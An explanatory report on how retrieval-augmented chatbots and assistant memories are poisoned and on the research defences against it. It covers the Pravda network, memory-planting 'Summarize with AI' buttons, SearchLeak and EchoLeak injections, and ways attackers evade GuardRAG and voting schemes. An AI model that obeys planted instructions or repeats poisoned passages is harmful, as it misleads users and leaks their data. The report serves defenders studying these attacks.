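Anyone with a website can add to the knowledge base of a chatbot that searches the web. The pro-Russian Pravda network does this through about 150 sites, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

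A real actor did this, although the purpose is partly inferred. The American Sunlight Project, the organisation behind Newport and Jankowicz's warning, thought the Pravda network was aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. The AI Incident Database quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, telling Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that propagandists have thought about influencing AI, but not that he speaks for the network.

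In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They asked the chatbots about false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%, according to Gizmodo. Seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles.

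The test measured how chatbots respond to questions about claims the network is already pushing, so the result doesn't mean that a third of all chatbot answers, or even a third of those about the war in Ukraine, contain Russian propaganda.

Other researchers have since found lower rates, and they attribute the results mainly to a lack of other sources. If few reliable sites have written about an obscure false claim, a search for it returns Pravda articles. On this view, more trustworthy coverage of neglected topics would help more than treating the chatbots as captured by a hostile state. Their audit was too small to settle how often chatbots repeat the network's claims.

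A lack of sources and deliberate manipulation can both be part of the explanation, since an attacker can look for gaps in the available sources and fill them. Security researchers call these gaps data voids. InfoconDB's *Mind the Data Voids* (2025), the announcement of a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, describes a demonstration by Tobias Diehl in which planted pages could lead Microsoft's Copilot to recommend dangerous installation instructions.

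In early 2026, a BBC reporter tested the same weakness by publishing a made-up hot-dog ranking. His page had almost no competition because hardly anyone else had published on the subject. The test was a research demonstration with no confirmed harm beyond a few silly answers, but a dishonest seller could do much the same for an obscure product.

### Live search or training data

Accounts of the Pravda network differ on how its claims reach chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez write about "retrieved data", which suggests live search. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, describing the same test, says the articles end up in major chatbots' training data.

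The best evidence that a chatbot found Pravda content through live search is a link to a Pravda article in its answer. ExecutiveGov reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab also found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. These links show that chatbots can find the pages, but not how often users get false answers, because a chatbot may cite a page to refute it.

The Pravda network has 3.6 million articles on the open web, so some have very likely ended up in training data too. But because the network mostly copies other outlets, a model that repeats a Pravda claim could also have learned it from Russian state media. Removing every Pravda page from the training data would not necessarily change the model's answer.

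False answers have been confirmed only in tests. Nobody has shown how many ordinary users received them or whether they changed anyone's mind. There is no single patch for this, as there was for EchoLeak. A search provider can exclude sites it knows about, but the network uses many sites that look independent and can add more.

### Companies that plant recommendations in an assistant's memory

The clearest public evidence of real-world attempts to poison AI memory comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) found ordinary companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant recommendations in people's assistants.

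Any company could attempt this by getting someone to click a link that opens their AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company, for example "as a trusted source for citations". If the assistant saves this, it may use the note in later conversations as though the user had asked for it. The victim submits the malicious request in this attack, unlike in MINJA, where the attacker sends his own requests to the agent.

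Microsoft looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind (its report's summary says "over 50") from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to save whole paragraphs of advertising. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, which provides ready-made code for adding these buttons to a website.

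The 50 prompts are often misreported. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes them as more than 50 companies. Microsoft didn't count how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction, and its email data would miss buttons people found while browsing.

These figures are therefore good evidence that people attempted these attacks but weak evidence that the attacks worked. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it confirmed no case in which a planted note had led to a bad decision. Its example of a finance chief who spends millions on a planted recommendation is hypothetical. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in Copilot. Copilot now filters known injection patterns and tries to separate users' instructions from outside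 content.

A user who suspects a planted memory can usually open the assistant's settings, read its saved memories and delete any that look wrong. United Nations University recommends doing this once a month for the consumer version of Copilot. Deleting a memory is much easier than removing a false claim from a model's weights, but it depends on users remembering to check.

Criminals could use memory for more than advertising. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher describes vulnerabilities in Microsoft's Copilot products, including one that let an attacker make lasting changes to the assistant's memory and steal data. He reported them in 2025 to Microsoft, which has since patched them.

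A vulnerability from June 2026 involved the same kind of link as the marketing buttons. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how a single click could make Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise search for emails, login codes and files and send them to an attacker. The Next Web explains that ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to catch the link because it led to a genuine microsoft.com address. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has patched it, according to OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026). SearchLeak was prompt injection but not RAG poisoning, because the attacker put the instruction in the link and planted nothing for Copilot to retrieve.

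### Cases that would go unreported

The July 2026 edition of MITRE's catalogue still listed both RAG Poisoning and AI Agent Context Poisoning as Demonstrated rather than Realized. That is cautious, given the Pravda network and the companies Microsoft found, and the public record probably misses other real cases.

False answers are the least likely to become public. An employee who gets a wrong sales figure from an assistant will probably assume the model made a mistake, since models often make mistakes without being attacked. If the attacker has since deleted the document, the company can work out what happened only if it recorded which passages the assistant used for each answer. Biased recommendations are even harder to notice, because people have little reason to ask for a second suggestion when the first looks reasonable.

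A company that catches an employee planting a false report may simply dismiss him. It may have no duty to tell anyone, since a false report doesn't necessarily expose personal data. We can therefore learn little from the public record about insiders like the one in ConfusedPilot.

Data theft is more likely to be discovered, but ShadowLeak's requests could have bypassed the employer's monitoring, and EchoLeak's email told Copilot not to mention the message. A vendor's statement that it knows of no exploitation is only as reliable as its logs. Security researchers also have a strong incentive to look for dramatic thefts in well-known products, which helps explain why most published vulnerabilities are of that kind. A wrong refund number planted in a small shop's chatbot might appear in the record only as a few customer complaints about fraud.

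## Defences for retrieval systems, 2024–2026

Slack and Microsoft could patch flaws in their own assistants, but no vendor's patch will remove a false page from the appliance shop's knowledge base. The shop has to protect itself by controlling what enters the collection, changing how the chatbot picks and uses passages, or cleaning up after somebody notices a wrong answer.

### Controlling what enters the knowledge base

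The shop's software automatically indexes product reviews, suppliers' PDFs and support tickets, so almost anyone can write to its knowledge base. The shop can allow only a few employees to add or change policy pages. It can also have a second employee approve each new source, such as a supplier's document folder, before the software indexes it.

The shop can also label each passage with its provenance, but this helps only if the software uses the label, for example by ignoring passages without an approved author when a customer asks about payments.

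The shop can also keep separate indexes for text it trusts and text it doesn't. If policies are in one index and customer reviews in another, the chatbot can search only the policies when someone asks about refunds. It then won't retrieve a fraudster's review, however well the review matches the question. This would also stop a planted review that uses CorruptRAG's trick of calling the genuine policy outdated. But the software has to recognise what a question is about, and it may send a vaguely worded one to the wrong index.

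None of this fully protects against insiders like the one in *ConfusedPilot*, and requiring approval for every sales report would slow everyone down. A company can reserve the strictest rules for the few pages that would do the most damage if wrong, such as those with bank details or refund numbers.

These controls suit a company's own documents because the company knows most of the people who wrote them and can reject a page. A chatbot that searches the open web has no such control. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, call it impractical to verify every document in a large or constantly changing collection. For web search, most protection has to come after a page is in the index.

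### Splitting and masking documents

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes two defences for the retriever. Both target documents that are unrelated to a question except for something an attacker has added, such as a copy of the question.

RAGPart reduces the effect of the added text by splitting documents:

1. It splits each document into five fragments and computes an embedding for each.
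2. It averages the embeddings of every possible group of three fragments, which gives ten embeddings per document.
3. It runs ten searches, each using a different one of the ten groups, and keeps the documents that appear in the most results.

Suppose an attacker copies the question into one of an irrelevant document's five fragments. That fragment then has a similarity score of 0.9, and the other four each score 0.1. With the dot product, the score of an averaged embedding is the average of the fragments' scores, so a group of three containing the altered fragment scores (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.37. A genuine page whose fragments all score 0.7 gets 0.7 in every search and ranks higher.

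RAGMask starts with more search results than the system needs. It hides a few tokens of a document at a time and recalculates the similarity to the question. If the score is *v* with the tokens and *v′* without them, RAGMask deletes the tokens when

*v* − *v′* ≥ *δ*

and then ranks the shortened documents again. In the earlier example, copying the question into the false refund notice raised its score from 0.66 to 0.91. With *δ* at 0.05, RAGMask would delete the copied question, and the notice would fall back to sixth place.

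Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences with four retrievers. For each question, they altered three random documents so that the retriever would pick them. They counted an attack as successful if the retriever returned at least one of them, whatever a chatbot would then have answered. The table shows results on NQ for two of the retrievers. In the "reworded" attack, a language model trained for the purpose rewrites the document to match the question without copying it.

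| Retriever | Measure | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Relevant document found, no attack | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| Contriever | Attack success, copied question | 78% | 3% | 4% |
| Contriever | Attack success, reworded | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| Multilingual E5 | Relevant document found, no attack | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| Multilingual E5 | Attack success, copied question | 73% | 0% | 9% |
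| Multilingual E5 | Attack success, reworded | 81% | 7% | 4% |

The defences stopped most of the attacks but made ordinary searches worse. Pathmanathan and colleagues say that both defences preserve the retriever's usefulness, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 78% to 54%. RAGMask's loss may be larger than the table shows, because the clean results were measured with one token hidden at a time and the attack results with ten.

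In a separate test on financial questions, RAGMask hid ten tokens at a time. With *δ* at 0.01, it cut attack success from 95% to 7%, but the share of questions with a relevant result fell from 74% to 66%. With *δ* at 0.05, that share was 73%, but 28% of the attacks worked. A strict setting also deletes some of the words that make a genuine page match a question, because those words raise the page's score too.

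Neither defence is much use against a false document that is already on topic. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that a page saying the capital of France is Berlin is a good match for a question about France's capital. A false refund notice is likewise a good match for a question about refunds. Deleting the copied question from a PoisonedRAG text would leave the false passage, which often works on its own. These defences are therefore better at stopping a seller who wants an advert to appear in unrelated searches than a fraudster who lies about refunds.

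### Removing passages that are too alike

*GuardRAG* targets planted passages that are on topic. Texts that an attacker writes to support the same false answer tend to resemble each other more than genuine passages do. GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and looks for a group of closely similar passages among the rest. It needs no training and no extra queries to the language model.

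To decide what counts as tight, it measures the distance from each passage's embedding to its nearest neighbour. It sorts these distances, finds the largest gap between two consecutive ones and uses the middle of that gap as the limit for grouping passages. If the limit is above about 0.70, it doesn't group anything. Otherwise, each group of at least three passages gets the score

*S* = *r* · log(*n* + 1) / (*σ* + *ε*)

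where *r* is the similarity between the question and the group's centre, *n* is the number of passages, *σ* is their average distance from the centre, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. GuardRAG deletes the group with the highest score.

One test question was what title Kasper Schmeichel's father received from a football statistics organisation in 1992. The correct answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper", but five planted passages contained "World's Best Defender" instead. Each planted passage was 0.32 to 0.36 from its nearest neighbour, while each of the five other passages was at least 0.61 from its own. The distance limit for grouping was therefore about 0.49, so only the planted passages formed a group. GuardRAG deleted them, and the model answered correctly.

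Jiao and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three datasets, planted five texts per question, and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response. GuardRAG cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG's texts from 77–87% to 2–8% with Llama-2-13B, and from 23–40% to 0–8% with GPT-4o.

GuardRAG's effect on accuracy for ordinary questions is unclear. With GuardRAG and no attack, the system answered 90% of questions correctly, but Jiao and colleagues don't report its accuracy without GuardRAG. When they added reworded copies of correct passages, accuracy fell to 72%, because GuardRAG often deleted the copies as a suspicious group. If the shop had written several pages stating its refund number to protect against PoisonedRAG, GuardRAG could delete them.

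GuardRAG can also delete genuine passages along with planted ones. When a question asked which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, it grouped five planted passages with four correct ones and removed all nine. The model still gave the right county, probably from what it had learned in training, but it couldn't supply the shop's refund number that way.

An attacker who knows how GuardRAG works can weaken it. Jiao and colleagues simulated an attacker who wrote 15 passages per question and used the defence's own feedback to choose five that were less alike. GuardRAG then reduced attack success only from 77% to 23%. An even simpler option is to plant only one or two passages, since GuardRAG ignores groups that small, and the CorruptRAG attack needs just one.

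### Letting passages vote

In 2024, Xiang and colleagues proposed RobustRAG, which applies the idea behind partition-and-vote training to retrieved passages:

1. The system gives the model each passage separately, together with the question, and collects one answer per passage.
2. It ignores replies that say the passage doesn't contain the answer.
3. It counts the remaining answers. For longer ones, it counts important words instead and keeps those that appear in enough of the answers.
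4. The model writes the final answer from what is left.

A planted passage can affect only the answer based on that passage. An instruction in the passage to ignore all other sources has no effect, because those sources aren't in the model's input at that point.

Suppose the shop's chatbot retrieves ten passages. Six support the genuine refund number, one supports an old number and three don't mention a number. In the worst case, each planted passage supports the old number and replaces a passage that supported the genuine number.

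| Passages the attacker replaces | Votes for the genuine number | Votes for the other number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | Correct |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | Correct |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | Correct |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Wrong |

With *n₁* votes for the leading answer and *n₂* for the runner-up, the answer is safe from *k* replaced passages as long as

*n₁* − *k* > *n₂* + *k*

Here that means *k* must be below 2.5. The proof doesn't depend on what the planted passages contain or how the attacker wrote them, so it also covers attackers who know the defence.

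Voting requires the retriever to find several genuine passages that are each enough to answer the question, as Pathmanathan and colleagues point out. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that this is often not the case on NQ. If the correct answer leads by two votes to none, replacing one passage is enough to cause a tie. If only one page in the collection has the shop's refund number, voting offers no protection. Voting also works poorly for questions that require combining facts from several passages, because the model never sees the passages together.

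The guarantee also no longer holds once planted passages make up half of the results. Even if all ten passages originally agreed, replacing five would tie the vote at five each. PoisonedRAG's planted texts often made up all five passages that the model read.

ReliabilityRAG (Shen et al., 2025) also takes into account how reliable each source is. It compares the answers from the separate passages and looks for the largest set in which no two contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with more reliable sources. For long lists of results, it draws several small samples that favour reliable sources and combines their answers.

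Treating a passage's rank as a sign of reliability makes sense for web search if the search engine ranks established sites higher. It makes less sense with an ordinary embedding retriever, because an attacker can get a passage ranked first by copying the question into it. For its own documents, the shop could use provenance labels instead.

### Results when many passages are planted

Jiao and colleagues compared these defences using PoisonedRAG's texts and the same ten candidate passages for each system. They also included InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the passages lead to an answer. The table shows attack success on NQ.

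| Defence | GPT-4o, 3 planted | GPT-4o, 5 planted | Llama-2-13B, 3 planted | Llama-2-13B, 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 40% | 68% | 80% |
| RobustRAG | 24% | 30% | 30% | 76% |
| InstructRAG | 22% | 78% | 34% | 80% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 14% | 37% | 14% | 30% |
| GuardRAG | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% |

With three planted passages, voting helped the older Llama model a lot but made almost no difference to GPT-4o. With five, some of the defences made the attack more successful. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to 30% of questions with no defence, 46% with ReliabilityRAG and 87% with InstructRAG. ReliabilityRAG may have raised the rate because GPT-4o can detect contradictions when it is given all the passages together, but not when it is given each one alone.

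The comparison somewhat favours GuardRAG, because its developers ran the tests and the attack produces the kind of group GuardRAG is designed to detect. RobustRAG's proof was not designed to cover cases where five of the ten passages are planted.

In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang, Xin and colleagues concluded that current defences don't provide robust protection. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites it as one of several benchmarks that found substantial weaknesses in existing defences. The 2025 benchmark predates RAGPart, RAGMask and GuardRAG, so its findings don't cover them.

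Defences can also make a chatbot slower and more expensive. In Jiao and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG took 12.0 seconds and used about 1,480 tokens per question, while ReliabilityRAG took 11.3 seconds and used 1,980 tokens. GuardRAG took 7.7 seconds and used 408 tokens, partly because it deletes passages before the model reads them. Jiao and colleagues ran these tests on two consumer graphics cards and give no time for a system without a defence. RAGPart avoids extra model calls but has to store and search ten embeddings for each document.

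### RAGuard and the attacks it doesn't cover

A defence that looks for groups will miss a single planted passage. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, describe a filter that is better suited to finding one. (An unrelated defence from 2025 has the same name.) The system answers the question once with all five passages, then five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. Each passage *i* gets the score

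*Aᵢ* = (1 − *sᵢ*) + *λ* · max(0, *ΔHᵢ*)

where *sᵢ* is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and *ΔHᵢ* is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is missing. The weight *λ* was 0.5 in the tests. The system removes the passage with the highest score and then writes the final answer. RAGuard also trains the retriever to rank planted passages lower, but this alone didn't stop the attacks.

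With 10% of the data poisoned, the filter cut attack success from 10.1% to zero for an ordinary retriever. Only 69 questions had a planted passage among the candidates, so the filter stopped about seven attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Kumar and colleagues ran each test once and used planted texts that were much weaker than PoisonedRAG's. They call testing against PoisonedRAG one of the most important next steps.

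They are unusually clear about what their defence doesn't cover. These are the attacks they exclude, with examples from the appliance shop.

| Attack left out | What it could look like at the shop |
|---|---|
| Opinion manipulation | Planted reviews change the answer to "Which washing machine is best?" |
| Planted instructions | A page tells the chatbot to give out the fraudster's number |
| Flooding | Thousands of irrelevant pages push the genuine policy out of the results |
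| Triggers | A passage affects answers only when the question contains a certain word |
| Hostile questions | The attacker puts the harmful text in the question itself |
| Attacks that use the models' internals | The attacker uses the retriever's weights to optimise a passage |

The filter might catch some planted instructions, because they tend to change the answer, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test this.

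The filter can also miss attacks it was built to catch. If two planted passages give the same false number, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither looks suspicious. A false answer may also be too similar to the correct one for the filter to notice, for example if a date is off by one year. A phone number with a few wrong digits would probably cause the same problem. And if only one genuine passage contains the answer, removing it changes the answer a lot, so the filter may delete the passage the customer needs.

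A company could combine this filter with GuardRAG to look for both single passages and groups of passages, but neither research team tested that combination. The filter needs six model calls before the final answer, so the shop might use it only for questions about payments.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When a customer reports a wrong refund number, the shop first has to find out where the chatbot got it. This is easy if the system recorded which passages it retrieved for each answer. Otherwise, an employee can ask the chatbot the same question again, but the retriever may return different passages.

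RAGForensics, a tool from 2025, uses a language model to work backwards from a reported wrong answer to the passages that support it. It can start only after someone has become suspicious. TRACE, the method that Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, looks for signs of an attack before the chatbot answers. It measures how strongly each token in a passage pushes the model towards starting an answer:

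influence of token *i* = ‖∇ log *P*(*y* | *x*)‖, with the gradient taken for *xᵢ*

*y* is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:", *x* is the input text and *xᵢ* is the embedding of token *i*. A token's influence is high if a small change to its embedding greatly changes the probability of the phrase. TRACE ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question, then looks for influential words or phrases that occur in several passages. It repeats the measurement with each of these in place of *y*, and raises an alert if the same influential tokens again appear in several passages.

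Such a phrase is often the attacker's false answer. In tests with five PoisonedRAG texts per question, TRACE identified at least part of the false answer in about 90% of cases on NQ and MS-MARCO, and in more than 70% on HotpotQA. The shop could then search the whole knowledge base for that phrase. With Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9 seconds for Chen and colleagues' version of RAGForensics.

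TRACE can't distinguish agreement among planted passages from agreement among correct ones. With balanced settings, it detected 88% of attacks but also raised an alert for 13% of ordinary questions. In a small test with 17 questions on which several genuine passages agreed, the false alarm rate was 39%.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If an attacker targeted 100 of 100,000 questions, TRACE would catch about 88 of them and raise around 13,000 false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first check before a closer investigation, not as an automatic block. TRACE may also miss attacks that use a single document, and it needs access to the model's internals, which a shop that rents its model usually doesn't have.

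### Deleting the document and its copies

Once the shop has found the fraudster's page, it should save a copy as evidence and then delete the page from both the document collection and the index. *ConfusedPilot* showed that deleting the original file may not immediately remove its passages and embeddings from the index, which stores them separately.

The shop should then search for the false number in other documents, including any where employees have pasted the chatbot's answers, and check everything else from the same account. If the false notice is a fake entry inside a customer's review, the shop has to edit the review or remove it entirely.

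If the chatbot has a memory, the shop also needs to delete any entries that contain the false number or came from conversations that used the planted page. If nobody can tell which entries are affected, deleting everything saved since the attack began is safer than trying to pick out the bad ones.

When the extent of the attack is unclear, the shop can rebuild the index from a pre-attack backup of the documents, then review later documents before adding them back. Rebuilding from the current collection would index any missed copies again. Afterwards, someone should ask the chatbot about the refund number in several ways and check which passages it uses. The shop should also use its records to find and warn the customers who received the fraudster's number.
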